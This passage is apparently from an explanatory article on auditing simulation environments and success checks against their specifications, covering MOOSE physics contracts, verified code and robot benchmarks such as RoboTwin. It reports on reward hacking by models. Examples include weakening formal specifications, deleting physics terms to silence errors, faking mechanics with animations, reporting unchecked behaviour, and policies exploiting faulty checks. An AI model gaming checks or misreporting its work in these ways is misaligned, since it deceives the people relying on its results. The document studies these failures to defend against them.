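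Even in the correct sketch, step 4 reveals three details that the specification doesn't settle. The factor 4/3 in the equation of motion assumes that the pole is a uniform rod, but no clause describes how its mass is distributed. If all the mass were at the middle, the constant $k$ that governs how fast the pole falls would be 21.6 instead of 15.8. The sketch also pushes left for any action other than 1, including invalid actions such as 7. And if the pole falls on step 500, both end-of-episode flags are true. These details aren't necessarily faults in the code, but somebody has to decide what the specification should require.

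### Procedures from software auditing

Checking code against a document is routine work for security auditors. Trail of Bits' *Spec-to-Code Compliance* is a security company's version of the procedure for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It has three verdicts besides met, missing and contradicted:

- Partial: the code meets the requirement on some paths only. The earlier mistake of writing `x > 2.4` without `abs`, which checks only one end of the track, would get this verdict.
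- Stronger than the specification: the code imposes a limit that no document mentions.
- Undecidable: the requirement is too vague to check, which is a fault in the document.

Each requirement goes to a separate agent because, according to Trail of Bits, an agent checking thirty requirements at once checks the first few properly but gives the rest only a plausible-looking check. An agent that reports that code is missing must list the searches it made. Two other agents then try to refute each reported mismatch between the code and the specification, one by rereading the code and the other by rereading the specification. If either succeeds, the procedure drops the finding.

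This guards against false alarms, but nobody tries to refute a verdict of "met", so an error that the first agent overlooks is not checked for again. Trail of Bits reports only a measurement of whether Claude hands the work to separate agents as intended, not of how many errors they find.

*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) gives accuracy figures from a security contest for eleven programs that run the Ethereum blockchain. The paper's system extracts numbered requirements from the specification documents and finds the relevant code with a keyword search, which a language model then refines. For each requirement, the system checks whether any code addresses it, whether that code is correct, and whether it handles every edge case. When one program fails a requirement, the system checks the same requirement in the others.

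The contest's judges accepted 17 of the system's 54 reports, and 13 of those 17 came from checking other programs for a known failure. Of the 37 rejected reports, 21 relied on assumptions about trust or scope that contradicted the contest's rules. An auditor of environments could make a similar mistake by assuming that a fallen pole must end the episode, when Isaac Lab's cart-pole environment is designed to let the episode continue.

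The version of the system used in the contest found none of the problems that the judges rated high or medium. After the contest, Kamba and Sannai ran an improved version on six of the programs, and it found 3 of 11 known problems, including 2 of the 3 rated high. They had based the improvements on what went wrong in the same contest, so the system could well do worse on new code.

Even so, such an audit can find a mistake that every implementation shares, because it compares each program with the document instead of with the other programs. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, likewise never lets a reference solution override the specification. In the Princeton team's card game, an auditor could catch a wrong damage value in the Python reference by checking it against the official card texts.

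*TestJack* splits each task description into 15 to 60 clauses and records whether the existing tests cover each one and whether the code implements it. If a clause has no test, the auditing agent writes a small program to test it. Auditing an environment requires both reading the code and running it. In the old versions of Ant and Humanoid, an auditor who only read the code would have found the contact penalty and marked the clause as met, although the simulator returned zeros for the contact forces. Printing the penalty while the robot stood on the ground would have revealed this.

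An auditing agent also needs a way to report that it can't decide. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an audit by an agent that hasn't seen the conversation in which the code was written. The agent can accept the program, send it back, or refer an ambiguity in the specification to a person. Without the third option, it would have to guess, for example, whether "12" in the specification means degrees.

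### Equations that a program can read back

All these audits rely on a person or a model to judge what the code means. For some kinds of simulation code an ordinary program can do it. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, uses MOOSE, an open-source platform for engineering simulations of heat, stress and flow. Heat in a solid, for example, obeys

$$\rho c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} - \nabla\cdot(k\,\nabla T) = q,$$

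where $T$ is the temperature, $\rho$ the density, $c$ the heat capacity, $k$ the thermal conductivity and $q$ the heat produced inside. A MOOSE input file doesn't contain this equation. It lists one object for each term: `HeatConductionTimeDerivative`, `HeatConduction` and `HeatSource`. Other objects describe what happens at the boundaries, such as a fixed temperature or cooling by the surrounding air.

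If the author leaves out the time derivative, the file still runs. It jumps to the final temperatures in one step, and the picture looks plausible.

An object's type fixes its mathematical meaning, so a program can reconstruct the equations by looking up each object in a table. The table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the study's reference files. The program produces a physics contract, a structured list of the equation's terms, the boundary and initial conditions, the coefficients, the time scheme and the domain. It then compares this contract with one that describes the intended physics. It matches variables by the terms that act on them, so a different variable name doesn't count as an error.

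The comparison gives an intent fidelity score,

$$\text{IFS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{check } j \text{ fails}]}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where each $j$ is one item of the intended contract and $w_j$ is its weight. Experts set the weights: 4 for a time derivative, 3 for the main operator in an equation, 2 for a coupling between variables or the type of a boundary or initial condition, 1 for a wrong value and 0.7 for a heat source or similar term.

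A simplified contract for a hot rod that cools at one end has a time derivative (4), conduction (3), a fixed temperature on the left (2), air cooling on the right (2), a starting temperature (2) and a conductivity of 3 (1), for a total of 14.

| Mistake in the file | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No time derivative | 1 − 4/14 = 0.71 |
| Fixed temperature on the right instead of air cooling | 1 − 2/14 = 0.86 |
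| Conductivity 0.3 instead of 3 | 1 − 1/14 = 0.93 |

Song and colleagues treat a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85, so only the missing time derivative would fail here. The mistake on the right-hand boundary would pass, but when they tried it in a simulation of their own, temperatures near that end were off by about 80 degrees. The threshold is even more lenient for long contracts. The hardest case in the study has ten terms and six boundary conditions, worth about 40 points under these weights. A file for that case could omit the time derivative of one of its three substances and still score around 0.90, so the list of failed checks is more useful than the score.

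The printed formula also has a gap, because it checks only for items in the intended contract and an unwanted extra term would not lower the score. The study's proof that a perfect score means a perfect match assumes that extra terms do lower the score, and the study's error reports list them, so the software probably checks for extra terms even though the formula does not.

### Results on 220 cases

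The study's benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 descriptions of simulations in plain language. Each gives all the values and conditions needed to determine the physics, and an expert wrote a reference file for each. Three models wrote input files in three ways: directly from the description, with a contract that they first extracted from the description, and with up to two rounds of corrections after a program compared the file with that contract. Average scores against the experts' contracts:

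| Model | Direct | With a contract | With a contract and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.782 |

For Sonnet, most of the gain came from writing down the contract before the code. For DeepSeek, most of it came from the comparison.

Another experiment compared this method with the usual repair loop, in which the model sees only run-time errors. In both conditions the same fixed program filled in routine details that MOOSE needs. The table gives shares of all 220 cases, in per cent, with 0.85 as the dividing line between right and wrong physics:

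| Model | Feedback | Ran, right physics | Ran, wrong physics | Didn't run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | run-time errors | 43.2 | 40.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | equations | 60.0 | 31.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | run-time errors | 42.3 | 40.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | equations | 56.8 | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | run-time errors | 35.0 | 39.1 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | equations | 60.0 | 27.7 | 12.3 |

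When files were repaired from run-time errors, about half of those that ran had the wrong physics. With feedback from the equations, about a third did. The standard for running was lenient, since a file counted if MOOSE began solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds.

Song and colleagues present this as a comparison of two kinds of feedback, but the two conditions also had different starting points. When the model received feedback from the equations, it began from an extracted contract, while in the other condition it began from a direct attempt. Judging by the first table, the contract alone could explain a good part of the improvement, especially for Sonnet.

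Some of the repairs made the physics worse. When an object refers to a material property that doesn't exist, deleting the object removes the error message. In one elasticity problem, the model deleted all the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. In another case, it removed two of three boundary conditions while fixing a small mismatch in a material property, and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.41.

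In a side experiment, Song and colleagues told DeepSeek to write whatever MOOSE would accept. MOOSE accepted 16 of 20 files, up from 4. One accepted file was supposed to simulate carbon entering a two-dimensional steel part as it cooled in oil, but it simulated temperature along a line and left out both the carbon and the oil.

### What gets past the comparison

The scores in both tables use contracts from the experts' reference files. A user who needs a new simulation has no such file, so in practice the model writes the contract itself. If it misreads "cooled by air at 20 degrees" as "held at 20 degrees", the contract and the code will contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. AutoEnv's validator has the same weakness, but a contract of a dozen lines is short enough for a person to check against the description.

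Using a different model to extract the contract helped little. DeepSeek scored 0.765 with its own contracts and 0.772 with GPT-5.4's. The gain may not come from better contracts, because 12 of the runs with DeepSeek's own contracts failed and counted as zero. Excluding them would raise that average to about 0.81, though those 12 cases may have been unusually hard.

Coefficients are the other weak point. MOOSE files often define a conductivity or a stiffness in a separate materials section, and the reconstruction can't always trace the value from there to the equation. Of 766 imperfect files from direct generation, 12.5 per cent had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these still had an average fidelity score of 0.94. Song and colleagues therefore added a second score, the share of coefficient and material facts in the reference that the generated file reproduces. They could compute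 it for 176 of 220 files, and 32 of these scored high on fidelity but low on coefficients. DeepSeek fully corrected 21 of 22 such files when given a list of the mismatches, but that list came from the reference files, which a user wouldn't have.

Feedback from the equations may make coefficients worse. In the second experiment, the coefficient part of the score was lower with this feedback for all three models (0.63 against 0.75 for Sonnet). Some of the drop may come from a fault in the reconstruction, which in one printed example read a diffusivity as text and counted it as wrong. If the rest is real, the models improved the structure of the equations but made the numbers in them less accurate, and Error B, a single wrong length, is a mistake in a number.

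### Which parts of an environment could be read back?

MOOSE solves engineering equations and has no policy, reward or episodes. Its files are easy to check because they are declarative, meaning they list what the simulation contains and leave the procedure to the engine. Song and colleagues got their method to work in small trials with four other equation languages. They expect it to need a different target for OpenFOAM, a fluid simulator that doesn't expose the terms of its equations in the same way.

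Parts of a reinforcement learning environment are declarative too:

| Part | What a program could compare | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuJoCo model file | every mass, length, joint limit and motor strength | whether the engine's contact model suits the task |
| Lists of reward, observation and termination terms, as in Isaac Lab and mjlab | which terms are present, and their weights | mistakes inside a term's function |
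| Settings for starting states and the time limit | ranges, number of steps | code that overrides the settings |
| Hand-written `step` function | named constants | signs, units, order of operations |

The model file is the best candidate for this kind of audit. It consists almost entirely of explicit numbers, so coefficients, which are hard to trace in MOOSE, would be easy to check. The comparison must account for the engine's conventions, such as MuJoCo's use of half-lengths for box sizes. It should also require every value to match, because a pole of the wrong length would barely lower a weighted average like the fidelity score.

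Reward terms are harder to audit. A table could give the meaning of a library's standard functions, as the table for MOOSE does for its objects, but it would have no entry for a function that the model wrote for the task. An auditor has to read that function or test it on a few states whose reward is known.

An audit should compare the specification with the values in the loaded environment rather than the text of the configuration file, because some mistakes, such as the misspelled field names in Isaac Lab, raise no error.

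This approach helps least with hand-written `step` functions like the one in the cart-pole sketch. A program could catch error B by comparing `HALF` with the specified half-length. Errors A, C and D are in formulas and logic, so catching them requires a reader or a test.

No published work appears to reconstruct a contract from a reinforcement learning environment and compare it with a specification. The closest proposal, by Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the user's text and produces the code. A language model would translate the text into a language made for describing reinforcement learning tasks, the user would correct that description, and a compiler would turn it into a simulator. If the compiler is correct, only the description needs to be audited.

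Such languages exist, mostly for planning problems and games. Ludii, a language for games, has a library of over 1,400 descriptions, some of them by designers with little or no programming experience. But its short files rely on defaults. The description of tic-tac-toe doesn't state that players take turns or that a full board is a draw, so a reader who doesn't know the defaults can't tell whether these rules are right. Soemers and colleagues propose the idea as a research programme but don't test it. AutoEnv's YAML files come close to such descriptions, but coding agents turn them into programs, and an agent, unlike a compiler, can misread a field.

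### Proofs of the wrong thing

Programmers who need more certainty than tests can give sometimes prove that a program is correct. They write a formal specification, and a verifier checks that the program satisfies it for every possible input. The proof doesn't cover requirements that are missing from the specification. For example, a function might be meant to return the first position of a number in a list, or −1 if the number isn't there. If the specification requires only that the result lie between −1 and the last position, a program that always returns −1 satisfies it.

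*From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model writes both the program and the formal specification. GPT-5.4 worked on 435 tasks, and the verifier proved that 298 of the programs met their specifications. Another check split each task description into clauses, and a model marked each clause as covered, missing, contradictory or ambiguous in the formal specification. This check rejected 51 of the 298, or 17 per cent. Of the rejected specifications, 17 contained nothing specific to the task, and the other 34 contradicted the description or were too unclear to match to it.

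The true number of inadequate specifications is probably higher, because the check accepts a specification that covers only one branch of the required behaviour. An expert who labelled all 298 without seeing the results agreed with 290 of the check's decisions. In four of the eight disagreements, the check had accepted a specification that contradicted the task.

On one set of tasks, Wang and Sun's instructions on how to write code and specifications for the verifier greatly reduced the rejection rate. The check rejected 24 of 142 proved programs from their full system and 54 of 104 from a version that went through similar rounds of repair without the instructions.

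A model can also weaken a specification that someone else wrote. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Ma from the one behind Eureka) trains models with a reward that depends on the verifier. A model could earn this reward by requiring less of the result, excluding difficult inputs, or telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. The system therefore extracts the specification from every submission and requires it to match the original exactly. A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes the verifier only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, which is never higher than the score for an honest partial proof.

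An environment's specification should likewise be in a file that the coding agent can't edit. Otherwise, an agent that has to resolve a mismatch over the cart-pole's angle limit could change either the code to 12 degrees or the specification to 12 radians, and both edits would satisfy an auditor who saw only the final versions.

### Errors in the specification itself

A protected specification can still state the wrong requirement, even in formal notation. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write formal specifications and proven programs in the language Lean. Coding agents flagged 80 of the benchmark's reference entries as faulty and found that 4 tasks were impossible as set. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

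Omissions may be even more common. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a coding benchmark, a specification passed only if models from three families all judged the same version specific enough. At one stage, the 1,699 specifications still awaiting approval had 8,539 reported gaps, about five each. GPT-5.6 rewrote 1,459 of these specifications, and the reviewing models accepted 95 per cent of the new versions. The reviewing models could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so their approval shows mainly that a specification covers what the tests check.

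Before any code exists, an engineer could also ask several models where two competent programmers might follow the specification and still write different environments. For the cart-pole, good answers would include the distribution of the pole's mass and which flags to set if the pole falls on step 500. Settling such points is easy at this stage, whereas changing the specification later can mean retraining the policy.

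Reviewers who look for gaps in a specification may miss a clear requirement that nobody wanted. The cart-pole specification unambiguously gives full reward to a policy that lets the cart creep towards the end of the track. Reviewers could discover this problem only by asking what the cart-pole is for or by watching what a trained policy does.

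## How can a success check be tested against the instruction?

A robot task is often specified only by an instruction such as "place the mouse on the stand", and the success check has to express that instruction in code. Authors commonly test the check by running a scripted expert, a program that already knows how to do the task, and confirming that the check accepts the result. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, keeps a starting scene only if its expert passes the check from that scene, and *ManipScope* (2026) describes a similar feasibility test.

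An expert demonstration shows only that the check accepts one way of doing the task. A trained policy may stop halfway, do something else, or finish by a route that the expert never takes. The check can then pass an execution that did not do the task (a false acceptance) or fail one that did (a false rejection). *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Song of the MOOSE study) calls these errors phantom success and silent failure. The paper's system, SimAudit, uses language models to look for both errors in 142 tasks from the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo.

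### A mouse in mid-air

SimAudit starts by giving an agent the instruction, the check with every function it calls, and the expert's program if there is one. The agent describes what must be true of the scene when the task is done, using only the instruction, and separately describes what the check accepts, using only the code. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand. The check requires the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the latest command to each gripper to be "open". It doesn't test the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand. Writing separate descriptions should keep the agent from reading the check's conditions into the instruction, although the agent can see both texts and the separation relies only on the prompt.

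The agent then predicts up to four states in which the check's result would differ from a person's judgment, and names the line of code responsible. For this task, one prediction was that the check would pass while the robot still held the mouse above the stand. Another was that it would pass if the robot pushed the stand along with the mouse.

Next, the agent writes a short program that builds the state in the unmodified simulator, using the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. The robot grasps the mouse, carries it over the stand, lifts it and receives the command to open its gripper. The check returns false before the command and true one physics step later, when the fingers haven't yet moved. The benchmark ends an episode at the first success, so it records the mouse as placed while the gripper still holds it 21 cm above the stand.

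Finally, SimAudit repeats the run with cameras on the objects, and a second model judges the pictures. This reviewer sees the instruction and the check's verdicts but never the code, so it can't adopt the interpretation of the task written into the code. It judged that the mouse was not on the stand, which confirmed the false acceptance. A defect counts only if the pictures clearly show the disagreement and either the robot could bring about the state or the object could rest there by itself. An object left floating by the agent's program doesn't count. The next section discusses how far to trust such reviewers.

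### What the audit found

The agent proposed 568 states, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. In the other 385, either the agent had misread the code or its program had failed to build the right state. Reading a check is evidently not a reliable way to predict its verdict.

The reviewer rejected about two thirds of the 183. On RoboTwin 2.0, 37 of 91 confirmed predictions depended on states that only the agent's program could create, and in 19 the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success. Removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 false acceptances and 21 false rejections. Two people examined all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. Auditing a task cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes.

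These tests suggest that the audit raises few false alarms, but they don't measure how many defects it misses. The agent made 568 proposals, exactly four for each task, so it always reached its limit and might have proposed more. A second audit also suggests that the first missed some defects. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched seven benchmarks by hand and found 22 bugs and four broader design problems. Both audits included a RoboTwin task in which the robot puts bottles into a bin. SimAudit found that the check passes while the robot still holds the bottle. Chen and colleagues found that it also passes when the robot knocks the bottle off the table and the bottle rolls into the accepted region.

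Song and colleagues describe the checks they audited as hand-written, so the 49 faulty tasks they found out of 142 cannot be used as an error rate for checks written by language models. Those checks can probably go wrong in the same ways, because the errors come from turning a sentence into conditions on a simulator.

### Five causes

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Example | False acceptances | False rejections |
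| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing condition | a bottle counts as shaken once the robot lifts it 3 cm | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | the robot must pick up two bottles, but the check also wants them at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |
| Proxy signal | the command "open" counts as an open gripper | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | a straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | blocks count as stacked while they topple | 3 | 0 |

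A proxy signal is a number that usually tracks the fact of interest, but it can cause both false passes and false failures. RoboTwin's checks treat a gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8 and as holding something if it was below 0.2. The mouse in mid-air passes because the open command arrives before the fingers move. In another task, the check fails while the command is 0.7, even though the cup stands correctly on its coaster and the arm has left.

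The benchmarks differ in which error is more common. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false acceptances, and many come from a few shared functions that test only contact and horizontal distance. Every task that calls such a function has the same fault, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. A coding agent that reuses a library's functions would reproduce the fault too. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects are false rejections, so simulated success rates can also be too low. One check rejects the digit 8 after a half turn, although the instruction doesn't mention orientation and the digit looks the same either way.

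Authors sometimes know that a success check is missing a condition. *ManipScope* acknowledges that some of its checks can pass when the robot grasps a wrong object along with the right one.

### Repairing a check

A check measures something, tests conditions on the measurements and decides when the verdict is final. Song and colleagues repair these parts in order:

1. Measure the physical state. The repaired check reads the force between the fingers and the mouse instead of the gripper command.
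2. Match the conditions to the instruction. The repair adds missing conditions, such as movement of the bottle in a shaking task, and removes conditions that the instruction doesn't mention.
3. Require success to last. The conditions must hold for one second before the check passes.

One step may not be enough. If the repair replaced only the gripper command, the check would pass while the mouse was still in mid-air. The mouse takes about 0.2 seconds to fall 21 cm after the fingers open, and during that time nothing grips it and it is still within 3 cm of the stand horizontally. With the one-second rule, the mouse has to land and stay near the stand.

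To test the repairs, Song and colleagues reran the scripted experts, and the repaired checks accepted 1,233 expert episodes. The team also kept the 61 states that had exposed the defects as a regression suite, a set of tests to rerun after every change. The expert episodes show that the repaired checks still accept the expert's route. But expert episodes hadn't revealed the original defects either, and a repair can introduce a false rejection on some other route. For example, a policy might set the mouse down properly and open its gripper, but leave one finger leaning against the mouse. Under the new rule, the mouse would still count as held because the gripper exerts a force on it, so the check would wrongly reject the episode.

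### How much do the scores change?

Song and colleagues scored the same runs of published robot policies with both the original and the repaired checks. They let each run continue after the original check first passed, so a policy that released the object a moment later could still count as successful.

| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Verdicts changed | Change in success rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
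| RoboTwin 2.0 | all 50 | 3.1 to 5.6% | −3.9 to −2.7 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with a known defect | 0 to 6.1% | −3.8 to 0 |
| RoboDojo | 11 with a known defect | 0.9 to 9.1% | +0.9 to +9.1 |

The largest figure, 9.1 per cent, comes from 10 of 110 runs by one policy on RoboDojo. Those runs covered only tasks with a known defect, so the share over the whole benchmark would probably be lower. The RoboTwin figures cover every task, so they better indicate how much a full benchmark score changes.

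An average over tasks can hide large errors in a single task. RoboTwin's bell task counts a press when the simulator reports a contact point, which it sometimes does across an air gap of up to 2 cm. With the repaired check, the policy X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 20 per cent. Another policy, π0.5, lost all its successes, while a third kept all of its own. In a task with a stapler, the original check failed every run by the policy Evo-1 because the stapler was a few degrees off an angle that is not in the instruction. The repaired check passed most of those runs.

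The number of defects with a given cause is a poor guide to how often that cause changes a verdict. Of the 205 verdicts that changed on RoboTwin across five policies, 92 involved pressing without touching and 50 involved successes that didn't last. The audit had listed only one defect of the second kind, a leaning stack of blocks. The re-scoring also exposed a phone that tips over within a second of being placed on its stand, which is further evidence that the audit missed some defects. Gripper commands caused 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects but only 15 of the corrected false acceptances, presumably because most policies that send the command then let go.

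The order of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found reversals, but they compared a policy with faster versions of itself, which approximate its calculations and so shouldn't do better. In one task, the instruction is to place a shoe on a mat, but the check also required the toe to point left. Removing this requirement reversed the order of two versions, raising the original policy from 65 to 74 per cent and a faster version only from 68 to 69. Versions of one policy have similar scores, so a small correction can change their order. Chance can also change it. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 runs each, and random variation over so few runs could easily produce a lead of 3 or 5 points.

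### The goal-state test for generated tasks

*RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) tests success checks that a language model has just written. A user describes a task with blocks in plain words. The model then specifies the objects and their starting positions, and writes the success check and a program that puts the blocks in their finished arrangement.

The test starts the simulation in this goal state and runs it for 50 steps without moving the robot, so that the blocks settle. The success check must then return true and keep returning true for another 50 steps. During those steps, no block may drift more than 1 cm, and a vertical shift of more than 2 cm counts as toppling. A quicker test before the simulation checks for impossible goals, such as block A on B, B on C and C on A.

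This test rejects a check that can never pass and a goal in which a tower falls over. It misses most false acceptances because it tries only a state in which the task is done. A check that always returned true would pass, and so would RoboTwin's faulty check for the mouse, which returns true and stays true when the mouse is on the stand and the grippers are open. The test can't reveal missing conditions, loose geometry or proxy signals, because a check with these flaws can still return true in a correct goal state. Nor can it detect a check that passes both for a stable tower and while a badly built one is falling.

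The test can also miss false rejections, because it tries only one finished arrangement and the instruction may allow many. The model also writes both the goal state and the check. If the user means left to right from the camera's view and the model uses the robot's, both programs will have the blocks in the same wrong order.

Repairing a task can make its success check accept wrong results. When a task fails, RoboPlayground may move the objects, relax a geometric limit or rewrite part of the check. Suppose a check requires two blocks to line up within 1 cm, but they settle 2 cm out of line. RoboPlayground could fix this by moving the blocks or by raising the limit to 5 cm, but the higher limit would also let a policy pass with a crooked row.

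Wang and colleagues had a language model score how well each check matched its instruction, from 0 to 100. With the full system, every task passed at its goal state, but the average score was only 73.6, below the 80 that their prompt defines as a sound check. With all validation switched off, only 12 per cent of tasks passed, yet the average score was 71.1. Validation therefore made the code work but did little to improve its match with the instruction. People who looked at pictures of the start and goal approved every task from the full system, but the pictures can't show what else a check would accept. The study used only 26 tasks, and a model's score is not an error rate, so it is still unknown how often generated checks are wrong.

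The goal-state test also works only if a finished task stays finished by itself. In cart-pole, an unpushed pole soon falls, so a correct check for an upright pole could fail during settling. The test would also miss error C (an angle limit of 12 radians), because a check with that error would still accept an upright pole and the test never tries a hanging one.

### Adding states that should fail

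A tester can extend the goal-state test with states that almost satisfy the instruction and with unusual ways of satisfying it. For the mouse and the stand, a small set would be:

| State | Correct verdict | Fault it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scene | fail | the task is already done |
| Mouse resting on the stand, gripper away | pass | the check can't pass |
| The same, with the mouse turned sideways | pass | unstated requirement |
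| Mouse held above the stand just after the "open" command | fail | proxy signal, missing condition |
| Mouse leaning against the side of the stand | fail | loose geometry |
| Mouse sliding off the edge of the stand | fail | transient success |

The starting scene is the easiest case to test, and testing it can reveal a fault. Chen and colleagues found that a RoboCasa task about moving an object between two counters sometimes used the same counter as both the start and the destination, so the task was complete before the robot moved.

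The verdicts should come from someone who has read the instruction but not the code, as with the expert-written assertions in PhysCodeBench. If the instruction doesn't determine a verdict, it needs another sentence. For example, "Put the bottle in the bin" doesn't rule out knocking the bottle in. The RoboTwin instruction includes picking up the bottle, so Chen and colleagues added a condition that the gripper be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. That condition is a proxy for picking up the bottle, and it would reject a robot that picked it up and tossed it in from the side.

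### The check as a training reward

Many systems use the success check as the reward, giving 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, with no shaping rewards for progress. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes several of these systems. It argues that average accuracy may be enough for a check that ranks finished policies or filters a fixed set of recordings, but that a check used as a training reward must not be wrong anywhere a search can reach.

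A success check that is usually right before training can still produce a policy that mostly triggers false acceptances. Suppose an untrained policy does the task in 1 of 1,000 attempts and triggers a false acceptance in 1 of 100, so the check is right 99 per cent of the time. Both behaviours earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more common. If they increase at the same rate until all other behaviour disappears, there are still 10 false acceptances for every real success, and about 91 per cent of the final policy's runs are false acceptances.

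The wrong behaviour may even earn a higher discounted return, because it is often quicker. If lowering the mouse onto the stand and letting go takes 20 more steps, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the return from stopping early is $1/0.99^{20} \approx 1.22$ times as large. The episode also ends at the first success, so a policy that gives the "open" command too early is never trained on the rest of the task.

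*Prism-GRPO* (2026) reports that some policies trained to make a robot move a can beside a pot struck the pot instead. The simulated collision pushed the pot unrealistically far, which satisfied the check's geometric condition. On a real robot, the same blow moved the pot much less, and these runs often failed. Wan and colleagues write that researchers had so far shown policies learning to satisfy a check without doing the task in language models rather than robots, but the pot case looks like an example in robotics.

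A false rejection slows learning because correct work earns no reward. Suppose an untrained policy does the task in 1 of 100 attempts. The chance that it gets no reward in 500 attempts is under 1 per cent, but this rises to 61 per cent if the check accepts only a tenth of the correct executions. A policy that does learn may acquire a needless habit, such as always pointing a shoe's toe to the left, but only if it can observe what the check requires. A policy that sees only pictures can't tell apart the two orientations of RoboDojo's digit 8. If both are equally common at the start, it might do the task perfectly and still earn a reward only half the time.

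False rejections are easier to notice in training than false acceptances, because people are more likely to investigate a success rate stuck at zero than one near 100 per cent. None of the studies above trained the same policy with a faulty check and a repaired one, so the size of either error's effect on training is unknown. Song and colleagues' figures could understate the problem for a policy trained directly on a faulty check, since training would reward the policy for exploiting the check's faults.

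Wan and colleagues propose a way to watch for this during training. For each saved version of the policy, the engineer takes the runs that passed the training check, scores them with checks that the policy never trained on, and records the share that fail. For the mouse, a second check could measure the mouse's height and its contact with the stand. If the training score rises while a growing share of the successful runs fail the second check, the policy is probably learning behavior that the training check falsely accepts.

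## Can language models audit the environments they write?

Language models now write entire robot simulations, including physics that no existing engine provides, and further copies of the same model can check the results. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes 25 such simulations, covering work such as welding, titration, folding laundry and driving a forklift. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, audited and repaired each simulation, then wrote and audited a total of 200 tasks.

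Asking agents for a good simulation wasn't enough. Without audits, they might replace missing mechanics with animations, tune parameters until the motion looked right, or report behaviour they had never checked. A video can't rule these faults out, because the same agent writes both the physics and the rendering, and could show a countertop in every frame that objects would fall through.

### Ten criteria and four auditors

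Aggarwal and Welleck define a good simulation by ten criteria in four groups, and give each group its own audit agent:

| Audit agent | Criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Realism | The physics is accurate enough for the task. The scene looks real. The scene and tasks match real work. Masses, friction and other parameters come from evidence where it exists. |
| Dynamics and solvability | Objects and liquids move realistically. Every interaction that the tasks need is physically possible. |
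| Speed, configuration and documentation | The simulation runs fast enough for training. Users can change its robot and scene through a shared library. A report gives the design and its sources. |
| Robustness | No series of legal robot actions produces infinite values or impossible states. |

The agent that builds the simulation has to supply evidence for each criterion, such as videos, physical measurements and assisted demonstrations. An assisted demonstration may use "phantom" forces, which no part of the robot applies. In one task, a robot has to copy a drawing onto a whiteboard. In the assisted demonstration, the robot's hand held a marker by finger contact alone, while a phantom force of 2.1 N pulled off the cap and another pressed the markers along all 34 strokes. The demonstration shows that each interaction is possible, but not that a robot can complete the drawing.

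The building agent first researches the activity and designs a scenario. It receives the instruction to build only after this, so that it doesn't rush the research. When it says it has finished, it receives a fixed message that its simulation is worse than the best existing ones. The message doesn't include how it is worse, so the agent has to look for the weaknesses itself.

The auditors then read the code, rerun experiments and report issues, and the building agent makes the repairs. The robustness auditor tries to break the simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take, because a policy in training could find the same actions. There are three rounds of audits, each with fresh auditors.

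Tasks go through a similar process, with up to three rounds and six auditors. The auditors check that the task is meaningful, that the scene suits it, that the success check is correct, that every required interaction is possible, that the reward measures progress, and that the tasks vary in difficulty.

### A glass of wine

One of the simulations has two robot arms, a 75 cl wine bottle and several glasses. In one task, the robot must pour 150 mL of red wine into a particular glass without spilling, then put the bottle back on its coaster. The success check accepts 135 to 165 mL.

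The simulation represents a full bottle as 93,750 particles, each 2 mm across. If each particle represents a 2 mm cube of liquid (0.008 mL), the bottle holds exactly 750 mL, and a correct pour of 150 mL is 18,750 particles. A success check that treated the particles as spheres would measure that pour as 79 mL and reject it without any error message.

The building agent's report lists 12 physics checks, including the load from the liquid's weight, the sloshing frequency and the point at which pouring starts. A sloshing check can use a known formula. In an upright cylinder of radius $R$ filled to depth $h$, liquid sways from side to side at a frequency of about

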